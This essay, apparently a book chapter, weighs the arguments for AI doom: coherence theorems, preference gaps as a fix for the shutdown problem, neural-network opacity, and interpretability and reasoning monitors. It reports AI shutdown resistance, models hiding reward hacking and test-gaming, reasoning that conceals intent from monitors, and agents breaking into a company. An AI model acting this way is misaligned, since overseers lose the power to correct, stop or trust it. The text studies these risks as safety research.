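Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and ten dollars. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A and seven dollars, and would make the same trades again. Its strategy is "dominated", meaning that another available strategy, here refusing to trade, would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

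An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody cheats it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis going in circles.

Independence is harder to defend this way. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), used a version of a famous experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

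u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m),

and the second requires 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), which is the same inequality the other way round.

Yudkowsky imagined a game in which a player with these preferences loses money. The player gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and the game continues if it lands tails. A switch decides whether the game then pays a certain $1 million or offers a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the flip, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so he pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. The coin lands tails. He now prefers the certain $1 million, so he pays another penny to set the switch back.

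Inconsistent beliefs can cause similar losses. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails should, by their own figures, trade one apple for a bet that gives them 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they would value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They would then lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin landed.

One reader of Thornley's post thought these arguments take too much for granted, because an agent with circular preferences might care more about them than about its money and so not mind paying. Another replied that such an agent would still lose time, energy and materials, so it would compete poorly. That seems right, and it is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, because the doom case is about AIs that compete successfully.

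### From car keys to steering

Yudkowsky had a simple version of this picture by November 2007. In "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values" he described a person who wants chocolate, so wants to get to the supermarket, so wants the car keys. He sketched a planner that gives utilities only to final outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility, but warned that deciding this way would take too much computation for real minds. "The Allais Paradox", posted in January 2008, contained an earlier version of the trick with the switch.

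Omohundro made the link to AI risk more directly. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he wrote that a system can represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it waste resources. He expected a self-improving AI to remove these vulnerabilities, protect its goals and gather resources.

By 2017 Yudkowsky was claiming that a family of theorems all pointed to the same structure, though he added in a footnote that his own demonstrations weren't proofs. He also admitted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing, but argued that a very powerful AI might still look consistent to us because we couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. In discussions with the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, he complained that people hear about expected utility and propose to build something that is good at optimising but doesn't use it. He thought they were mistaking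 the structure that makes plans work for optional formalism.

Utility functions play a minor role in Yudkowsky's 2022 list. He mentions them in item 21, on why reality corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. Item 22, on the simple core of intelligence, and item 24, on the two plans for alignment, can both be understood without expected utility theory. The theory still matters in item 23, which is about switching an AI off.

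The 2025 book relies on an even weaker premise. In the chapter "Learning to Want", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to keep going when it meets obstacles, and they count that as wanting. As in Bensinger's Stockfish example, the system only has to keep steering towards an outcome. An AI could do this, and be lethal, even with a few preferences that no utility function could describe. The premise therefore counts as reworded. Yudkowsky replaced a claim about every choice an agent might make with a claim about how it behaves when it has a task, and the new claim rests more on the argument about training than on theorems.

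### The robot that only twitches

Shah's 2018 objection explains why the theorems alone can't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. A robot whose motors run off a random number generator only twitches, but it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does at each moment and 0 to anything else. A similar function can be written for a rock, or for an AI that always obeys. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarises the argument as saying that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He thinks this is technically sound but misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

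How much an agent's utility function matters plausibly depends on how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. The robot's utility function only restates the list of its twitches, so it doesn't help predict the next one. "Stockfish wants to win" is four words long and helps predict Stockfish's moves in millions of positions that nobody has seen. When a short description of an agent's goal predicts this much, it is reasonable to worry about what else the agent would do to achieve that goal.

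Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagreed with Shah. She argued that consistency doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour but does push agents towards it, because an agent that breaks the consistency rules does worse by its own standards in at least some situations. A creature that only twitches is already consistent, so it has no inconsistency to fix. But if a creature usually gathers food and sometimes gives something up to have it taken away, it has a reason to change, and the most likely change is to get better at gathering food.

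The argument has more content if we say what the agent's values are about. Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider an agent in a world without chance that cares only about the final state. Suppose it can reach either a castle or a harbour from each of two villages. If it goes to the castle from one village and to the harbour from the other, it either values the two destinations equally or has made a mistake in one of the villages. Shah's trick doesn't work here because the agent is assumed not to care how it reached its destination.

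Yudkowsky's 2017 essay makes the same assumption. In his longest example, a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1 million on a liver for one child or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If Robert buys the liver and not the machine, he could have saved more people with the same money. To avoid such mistakes, he must spend as if he put a consistent price on a life. But Yudkowsky has to suppose at the start that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. The consistent price follows from that goal, and the argument doesn't show that Robert, or an AI, must have such a goal.

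In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Yudkowsky returned to the dispute and said Shah had missed how the argument works. He argued that developers train AIs in environments that grade later results, where an AI that goes in circles scores badly. Training would therefore remove the peculiar preferences that Shah's construction needs an AI to have about its own history. He thought this was why the agents went through with the break-in.

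A commenter answered that this was a good argument, but that it was the missing half of the old one, because somebody has to show that an AI will care about outcomes before consistency makes it dangerous. The commenter expected powerful AIs to care almost entirely about outcomes, partly because of how companies now train them, but thought the lack of a proof left room for technical work on safety. He illustrated why caring about outcomes matters with a classroom stock market where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they end up with and only want the prices to show rude or funny numbers, so they leave easy profits unclaimed. Somebody else pointed out that those pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to players who traded consistently.

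Shah has the stronger case on the narrow point, and he has never claimed that AI is safe. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but that the reasons to expect this are intuition and evidence, not a theorem. Yudkowsky's 2026 reply also relies on intuition and evidence.

### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley's objection is about completeness, the condition that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If you had to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might not prefer either one. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, as it would with two identical piles of cash. But you might well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser.

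He then looked for a theorem showing that such an agent must sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and found none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Proofs that use sure-loss bets, like the one about the coin, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem, Yudkowsky's favourite, is about dominated strategies, but its proof assumes completeness.

There is a money pump for gaps, but an agent can escape it. Suppose the agent prefers the egg to a slightly damaged egg but has a gap between each egg and the album. It might swap the perfect egg for the album and later swap the album for the damaged egg, ending up with a damaged egg when it could have kept a perfect one. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Under this rule the agent can still take the album, but it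 won't then exchange it for the damaged egg. Since it never preferred the damaged egg to the album, the rule doesn't make it act against any preference. He proved that this works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades it will face and its own later choices.

Some readers disliked the title, since all the theorems he lists are real and are in some sense about coherence. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. This objection doesn't change the fact that people had been citing the theorems for a conclusion they don't support.

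A more serious reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, offered to supply the missing proof. It said that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. Thornley answered that the rule blocks this, and Yudkowsky asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, breaks the theorem's conditions and isn't dominated. Other readers suggested an AI that leaves gaps in its preferences because filling them all takes too much computing, or because it learned its values from people, who have gaps too. They also suggested an AI that developers train to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever anyone offers it.

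The rule has its own weaknesses. An agent that remembers everything it has turned down gradually commits itself to treating some things as better than others. Thornley accepted that after enough varied choices it must act as if its preferences were complete, though it might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it. He also became less sure that advanced AIs would know in advance what trades they face. One reader objected, roughly, that an agent can't refuse what a stronger one forces on it.

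Gaps in an agent's preferences can also leave it worse off even if nobody tricks it. Suppose an agent cares about two things, P and Q, and won't trade one for the other. A coin flip decides whether it is offered 10 more units of P for 1 unit of Q, or 10 more of Q for 1 of P. If it keeps what it has whenever it faces a gap, it will refuse either offer. If it had committed beforehand to accept whichever offer came, it would have expected to gain 4.5 units of each. Wentworth and Lorell argued along these lines in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), treating an agent with gaps as a committee whose members could all gain by striking a deal. This is a good reason to expect a clever agent to close some of its gaps, but it doesn't show that the agent would close all of them.

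More important for the doom case, a gap in an agent's preferences makes people safer only if it is in the right place, and most gaps wouldn't be. An agent with gaps often behaves like a committee that acts only when every member approves or none objects. Members with different goals would still approve of gathering resources, so replacing one utility function with several leaves instrumental convergence largely intact.

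### Letting people press the button

The right place might be the choice between running and being switched off. In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an AI that accepts correction. They wanted it to let its programmers change it or shut it down, avoid deceiving them, keep the safety mechanisms working, and pass these behaviours on to any new AIs it built.

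An ordinary expected utility maximiser can have a reason to disable its own shutdown button. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button, and disabling it reduces the AI's utility by 1. The AI's expected utility is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If programmers raised the utility of shutdown to 20, the AI would do better by getting somebody to press the button.

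Making shutdown worth exactly 10 leaves the AI with nothing to gain either way, but only while the value of its task stays the same. If it finds a better way to do the task, worth 13, it expects 11.5 from leaving the button alone and 12 from disabling it. As with the piles of cash, a small change ends the indifference. Armstrong had proposed adding a correction that keeps the two sides equal whatever the AI discovers. The paper showed that an AI made indifferent in this way has no reason to keep the button connected, or to make sure that the AIs it builds will obey it. None of the proposals in the paper met all the requirements.

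In item 23 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. He took this failure as support for his view that accepting correction gets in the way of almost any goal.

Thornley's 2024 paper "The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution" proposes a way round this. His AI has preferences between futures in which people shut it down at the same time, but none between futures in which they shut it down at different times. For example, an AI might make 5 useful things if people shut it down today and 100 if it ran all week, and one fewer in either case if it used resources to disable the button. An expected-utility maximiser facing a 50% chance of shutdown compares an expected 52.5 things with 99 and disables the button. Thornley's AI considers each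 shutdown time separately. Resisting would mean making 4 things instead of 5 in the future where it shuts down today, and 99 instead of 100 in the future where it runs all week. Resisting is worse in both, so it leaves the button alone.

The preference gap alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent with no preference between two options may pick either. Thornley's proposal also needs a rule that the AI never chooses an option that is worse than another at every possible shutdown time. With that rule, unlike with indifference, finding a better way to do the task doesn't give the AI a reason to give anything up for more time, even though it makes running longer more productive. The committee's bargain wouldn't obviously undo this either. This AI accepts a bargain only if it improves the results at each shutdown time, and swapping an early shutdown for a late one doesn't do that.

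Such an AI may be hard to train. When developers reward long tasks, an AI that keeps running usually scores better than one that stops, so ordinary training pushes it to care about staying on. Thornley and colleagues tried to counteract this by giving simple agents in small grid worlds less reward each time they repeated a run of the same length. The agents learned to vary how long they ran while still doing well at their tasks. This is encouraging, but the agents were too simple to understand what a shutdown button was or to pretend not to mind one. Even an AI that doesn't mind being switched off might harm people for the sake of its task, and it could do terrible damage before anybody decides to switch it off.

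If the design worked on a superintelligence, people could survive some mistakes and correct them. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all the danger to their having no such chance, so completeness matters a good deal here, even though almost none of the rest of the book's argument depends on it. Its effect on the overall estimate depends on whether anyone makes the design work in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that, and a 50% chance that whoever builds the first superintelligence then uses the design. Even if using it always saved everyone, a 95% estimate of doom would fall only to about 86%. Someone who thinks the design is promising and expects companies to adopt it should lower the estimate much further.

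### What language models seem to prefer

The argument so far has been about hypothetical agents, but in "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the preferences of real language models. They described hundreds of possible events and had each model choose between pairs of them many times, presenting each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices.

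More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and utilities predicted their choices better. Their preferences between gambles came closer to the expected utility formula. They were also more opposed to having their values changed. Taken at face value, these results are what Yudkowsky and Omohundro would have predicted, and nobody had trained the models to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

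Critics doubt that the answers measure anything so stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that surveys of language models' values gave considerably different results after small changes in how the questions were presented. A model that prefers A to B in one format and B to A in another may not have a settled preference. Larger models may also just be better at answering questionnaires consistently, without those answers guiding what they do.

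The method can't distinguish indifference from a gap, which limits its use for Thornley's question. If a model has to pick A or B and splits its choices evenly, either could be the reason, but a utility model represents both as a tie. His egg example suggests a better test, which is to make A slightly more attractive and see whether the split changes. If the split barely changes after that improvement, and barely changes after a similar improvement to B, the model is behaving like someone with a gap. Preferences copied from human writing might contain many such gaps.

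Yudkowsky now expects consistency to come from training on tasks with graded results, but the study mainly compared less capable models with more capable ones, so even a perfect questionnaire would not have tested his explanation. A more direct test would train one model to carry out long tasks and measure its preferences and behaviour before and after. Researchers could include a shutdown button that the model can disable only by giving something up. If training made the model more consistent in general but no more willing to make that sacrifice to stay on, Thornley's hope would be much more plausible.

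## Neural networks, from the wrong road to the opaque one

Researchers use questionnaires and staged tests to find out what a language model prefers because they can't read its preferences off its weights. Yudkowsky was already complaining in 2006 that nobody could see what a neural network was doing. He also doubted that neural networks would lead to general intelligence, and he thought people would need to understand intelligence before they could build it. Critics and defenders often conflate these claims when they argue about his record, but the doom case uses only the complaint about opacity.

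### Why Yudkowsky was unimpressed

In "The 'Outside the Box' Box" (October 2007), Yudkowsky made fun of people who thought neural networks were a daring new idea. He wrote that everyone outside the field named them when asked what would succeed where logic had failed. The idea was three decades old, and there was still no general intelligence.

He told the longer history in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", posted on 17 November 2008. ("Connectionist" AI is AI made of networks.) It began in 1957 with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network with one layer of weights that answers yes if the weighted total of its inputs is high enough. With two inputs x and y, it says yes when

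w₁x + w₂y + b > 0.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a perceptron can't learn "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. To get 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be zero or less. To get 1 when only one input is 1, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

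A second layer solves the problem if the first layer does something other than multiply and add. For example,

max(0, x + y) − 2 · max(0, x + y − 1)

gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The difficulty was finding good weights for such networks without writing them by hand. Backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating the slopes that gradient descent needs, made this practical. Yudkowsky counted seventeen years between the perceptron and backpropagation, and said that without knowing the history he would have guessed somewhere between five minutes and three days. He took this as a warning to anyone who thought work on Friendly AI could wait because AI was thirty years away.

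His main complaint was that people went from saying logical AI had failed to concluding that networks would work, as if those were the only two options. He noted that networks had also been failing for thirty years, but didn't think this alone supported any conclusion either. In other essays he attacked the argument that networks must become intelligent because they resemble brains. He wrote that an earthworm has a brain too, and that trained networks shared only a "spiderwebby look" with biological neurons.

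Yudkowsky was at least as critical of classic symbolic AI, which used rules and statements such as "Socrates is human". He believed it wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. It is therefore misleading to say that he expected people to hand-code an AI, if that means typing in its knowledge. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he had described intelligence as a system of specialised, interdependent processes, at levels running from code up to deliberation. In 2008 he spoke well of Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on others. These networks can learn from data, and their method of updating is provably correct. He wanted designers to understand how the machine learned, even if they didn't write down everything it knew.

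He was also impressed by a robot that learned to run in about a minute under the control of a neural network, so his objection was never to neurons as such. The network had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and he stressed that its builders knew how it worked.

### Building something without understanding it

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a conversation with a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Even if you could build an AI that way, he said, you would have no reason to predict that it would do anything good, and for all you knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

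The post lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complicated enough to wake up.
- Type in a huge number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and copy it piece by piece.
- Rerun evolution on a vast computer.

Yudkowsky said that copying a brain and rerunning evolution would both work given enough time and resources. He didn't say this about the supercomputer approach, which in hindsight is the closest of the five to what companies did.

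He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised things you could do with acid and never asked for a theory of chemistry. He also said it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the idea of aerodynamic lift. Years later, one reader replied that the Montgolfier brothers saw fabric rise over a fire and built a hot air balloon that flew, even though they wrongly thought the smoke was lifting it.

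This is a good reply, and deep learning has gone much the same way. Engineers tried things, kept what improved the loss and often explained it afterwards. Another reader defended the 2008 claim by pointing out that gradient descent does most of the building, has no understanding of intelligence, and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. On this reading, Yudkowsky was right that building without understanding is inefficient. But he had presented the lack of understanding as a reason to expect failure, and inefficiency does not stop companies that can pay for it.

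Robin Hanson raised a different objection at the time. He warned that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone counting on future insights has to ask how often they arrive and how many are needed. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody will find them soon. They may well exist, but companies have since built very capable systems without first finding them.

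### Wrong about the date, or about more than that

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who predicted early that networks would keep improving as people made them larger, defended Yudkowsky in 2023. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky never denied that networks could work. His main objection was that they would be black boxes, and far harder to make safe than a system designed from the start for mathematical analysis. He got the timing wrong, as did nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked at networks. Gwern was already very interested in them in 2008, and remembered that even their greatest enthusiasts had little to show except winning a contest to read handwritten digits.

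Gwern named Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as an exception. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but partly because he expected a lot of help from neuroscience, most of which turned out to be unnecessary. Another reader thought more evidence had been available at the time. In a 2007 lecture, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a network that compressed pictures of handwritten characters into a layer of a few dozen neurons and learned to reproduce them. It did most of its learning without labels, so people could train it on a lot of data without sorting it first.

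Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's defenders are avoiding the obvious conclusion that he was wrong. Turner collected Yudkowsky's early remarks, including a comment in which he called himself "no fan of neurons", and asked whether somebody who expected networks to succeed would have written them. One defender answered that the networks of 2007 didn't lead to general intelligence, and that other ideas had to come first. Turner found this trivial, because enthusiasts in 2007 were excited about where the research could go, not about programs that had already failed. The defender then accepted that the remarks were some evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement about what would work.

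The same defender had suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of networks even if he had seen it, to avoid encouraging a dangerous technology. Turner replied that Yudkowsky could have said nothing, or could have published a coded fingerprint of his prediction, which reveals nothing until the author releases the original text. Turner argued that if such a fingerprint would have raised our opinion of Yudkowsky, the lack of one must lower it. This is correct, but the effect may be small. Suppose 20% of good forecasters and 2% of poor ones would have published a fingerprint. If we start with a 50% chance that Yudkowsky is a good forecaster, finding no fingerprint lowers it only to about 45%.

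Yudkowsky has called his expectation about neural networks a mistake and said that Gwern did better. He remained doubtful for a long time. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope understood him to think, as late as 2023, that existing methods wouldn't scale to AGI, though the surge of investment might lead researchers to something that would. In a TED talk that year, Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two" more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.

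Gwern is right that the early texts object to neural networks on safety grounds, and that this objection doesn't depend on when networks succeed. But "wrong only on timing" understates the error, because Yudkowsky was also wrong to think that people trying to build AI without a theory were probably wasting their time.

The mistake doesn't directly weaken the case for doom, since nobody could build superhuman AI with present methods if networks were still as weak as they were in 2008. Turner's stronger point is about a habit of reasoning. Yudkowsky used to say that networks wouldn't become intelligent just because they resemble brains, and he now says that they won't acquire human values just because people train them on human behaviour. Both warnings are sound if the resemblance is superficial. But he was wrong to treat it as uninformative about intelligence, so he needs a specific reason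 to treat it as uninformative about values. The argument that different goals can fit the same training data is such a reason, and it has to be judged on its own merits.

### Clouds, tanks and loans

In 2006 Yudkowsky told a story about army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did very well on photographs the researchers had kept aside for testing, but was useless when the Pentagon tried it. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal, since he couldn't find a first-hand report, but said such failures were a serious concern for anyone building a network. If the researchers had been able to read what the network had learned, they would have noticed the problem before the Pentagon tried it.

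He and Nick Bostrom later gave the example of a bank that uses a program to approve loans. The program never sees an applicant's race but starts turning down black applicants anyway. If the program is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which asks a series of simple questions, an auditor can follow it and might discover that it is using addresses as a substitute for race.

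In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky applied the same complaint to Friendly AI. He wrote that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that the people who developed them hadn't been thinking about long-term safety. His nightmare was that humanity would have mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that could be used to build an AI but couldn't be used to build a friendly one without redoing thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K bug, where programmers who saved space by storing years as two digits left an expensive problem for their successors. The scenario is very close to how he describes the present, and it's probably the best prediction in the early texts.

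His view of opacity wasn't entirely consistent, however. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he said that a neural network was more analysable than an old logical program, because the network at least does its thinking on a chip, where somebody can look at it. In a program with the line "Human(Socrates)", most of the thinking happened in the head of the person who typed it. He was probably comparing how much real work each system does, not how easy it would be to check for dangerous goals, but his example shows that a program isn't transparent just because its parts have English names.

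### Items 25 to 33

By 2022 Yudkowsky had expanded the chapter's complaint into nine items of his list. In item 25 he writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of weights, and that a picture of which words a network attends to does not show whether it is planning to kill us.

In item 26 he argued that even knowing what an AI was planning wouldn't save us. If one company found that its AI was plotting to kill people and refused to run it, another company would build something similar a couple of years later. Knowing that a moderately strong system has such plans doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system without them.

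Item 27 concerns a tempting misuse of such knowledge, which is to train the AI until a detector stops finding bad thoughts. Suppose 50 of 100 systems have bad goals, and a detector catches 45 of them and never accuses a good one. If developers discard the systems it catches, 5 of the remaining 55 are bad, or about 9%. Now suppose they instead retrain those 45 until all of them pass. If 15 become good and 30 learn to hide their bad goals, 35 of the 100 systems are bad, and the detector can no longer find any of them. Retraining produces more good systems than discarding does, but it also makes any system that passes much more likely to be bad.

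The next few items are about checking an AI's output rather than its thoughts. People can't foresee every option a cleverer system will consider (item 28), or trace all the effects of its proposals (item 29). If its plan is good enough to save the world and beyond what people could have devised, they probably can't verify it either (item 30). A system that understands its situation can also choose its behaviour to mislead them, including about how clever it is (item 31).

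In item 32 Yudkowsky wrote that words show only the surface of human thought, so training on human text doesn't teach a machine to think as people do underneath. In item 33 he concluded that a network's thoughts are probably so alien that they would make little sense to us even if we could see them.

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize much of this in their 2025 book with the phrase "grown, not crafted." They compare an engineer's knowledge of the weights to a biologist's knowledge of a genome, since you can have a complete list of somebody's DNA and still not know what that person will think tomorrow. The wording is new, but the safety complaint is the same as in 2006, so this premise counts as kept. Yudkowsky dropped his doubts about whether networks would work, but the case for doom didn't depend on them.

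### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers mean. When a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to one idea, because the network stores more ideas than it has places to put them. Researchers therefore look for directions. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the list a as a sum

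a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The tool learns a huge dictionary of features but may use only a few of them for any one word. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which used related methods to trace how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it had often picked a line's last word before beginning the line. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used some of the same features for all three. Results like these count against item 33, because an utterly alien mind would be unlikely to have features that people can recognise as smallness or a planned rhyme.

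The model's arithmetic fits Yudkowsky's view better. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. This account was false, though apparently not intended to deceive, and the researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal workings.

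They also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is enough to show that item 25's "no idea" was too strong by 2025, but far from enough to check everything a model might be planning.

A second Anthropic study tested whether people could find a bad goal hidden in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that included chocolate, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, using interpretability tools, interviews with the model and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was no smarter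 than they were. The training data also contained strong clues, which might not exist if an AI developed a goal on its own.

Anthropic also used interpretability before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's outputs often included statements that it seemed to be in a test, so researchers suppressed the features associated with being in a test. The model then misbehaved more in some of the tests. Suppressing the features partly corrected for the problem in item 31, which behavioural tests alone couldn't have done.

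Other results were discouraging. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests, and found that a linear probe, a much simpler tool, worked better. A probe learns one direction w from labelled examples and gives a warning when w · a is high. It can be very accurate, but somebody has to provide examples of what it should look for. Researchers can easily collect harmful requests, but they have no examples of a superintelligence planning a takeover, so they would have to hope that a probe trained on staged deception also recognised the real thing. In May 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability wouldn't reliably find deceptive AI, and that people should use it as one safeguard among several. He has spent years trying to make it work, so his doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's.

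### Thoughts in plain English

In late 2024, companies began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning without decoding the models' activations, so developers can have a second model monitor it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. The model sometimes wrote that it was going to hack the test. When it was penalised for such thoughts, it stopped writing them but often kept cheating, as Yudkowsky had predicted in item 27. The researchers recommended that developers not train against the monitor, even though this means accepting some visible bad behaviour.

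A model's written reasoning may also leave things out. For "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Anthropic's researchers added hints to exam questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought this was less worrying than it sounds, because the models didn't need to write anything down to use a hint. They argued that when a task is so hard that a model must work through it in writing, hiding the work is much more difficult, and they found that models struggled to do so without substantial help. A plot to escape human control would presumably be a hard task. But a more capable model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so fewer tasks will require written work.

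The protection that readable reasoning offers depends on how companies train their models, and it can weaken without anybody deciding to give it up. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This weakens the hope that readable reasoning would make up for unreadable weights, particularly because Astra is one of the most capable models anyone has built. The finding doesn't show that Astra has bad goals or that monitoring no longer works, but it does mean that developers can't assume they will keep this way of checking a model long enough to use it on a superintelligence.

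Yudkowsky's list didn't anticipate that the most capable systems would spend several years doing much of their work in English. In item 32, he explains why words might be a poor record of what a machine thinks, but Baker's team found that such a record can still reveal misbehavior. People may lose this way of monitoring systems, but what they learn before then will still matter.

### Opaque compared with what

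Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023) that calling neural networks black boxes is misleading. Developers can see and change every number in a network. They can run it on the same input a thousand times, delete part of the network to see what changes, or go back to yesterday's copy if an experiment goes wrong. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Parents and teachers still bring up mostly decent people by controlling some of what a child experiences, and gradient descent gives developers far more influence than that.

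Access to a network's internals does matter. Anthropic's researchers could catch the model misdescribing its arithmetic only because they had its activations, while a psychologist who suspects a person of misdescribing their own reasoning has much less evidence. But a child starts with a human brain, which inclines it to care what others think, and parents rely on this without needing to understand it. We trust people partly because we know what people are usually like. Developers can't assume as much about a network, so they need to understand it better than parents understand a child.

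Comparing networks with other ways of building AI helps the optimists more. Yudkowsky preferred a design that people fully understood, but nobody had one that worked. Of the two methods he expected to work eventually, a copied brain would be about as hard to read as a network, though it would at least begin with human values. Evolved programs might be worse, and Yudkowsky also rejected them in the 2006 chapter, because they may do something extra that no test reveals. Even ordinary software grows until no single person understands all of it. If capable AI was bound to be complicated, networks may be among the easier kinds to study, because they repeat one simple operation and researchers can experiment on them as often as they like.

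This weakens Sabien's claim that the switch to deep learning made the outlook worse. It did if the alternative was a design that people fully understood, but it may not have if the alternative was one they also understood poorly.

The case for doom relies on models being opaque, because Yudkowsky's confidence depends on developers being unable to learn from failures while those are still harmless. If developers had a tool that could reliably read the goals of today's models, they could do so. Item 26 says the tool wouldn't tell them how to build a better model, but they could train many small models in different ways, see which methods produced the goals they wanted, and discard the rest. In the example of the burning building, they could tell the robot that wants the exit from the one that wants green signs before anyone followed either one.

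The tool would have to keep working on systems much smarter than those it was tested on, so it wouldn't remove the danger of the first critical try. But it would remove a large part of the case for near-certain doom. That case therefore depends heavily on networks staying opaque, which researchers are trying to change. Yudkowsky was right in 2006 that networks are hard to read, but to be nearly certain of doom he also has to predict that people won't learn to read them well enough in time. The evidence from 2025 shows real progress on small questions and much less on the one he cares about, which supports pessimism more than near-certainty.

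## The search for a provably Friendly AI and its end

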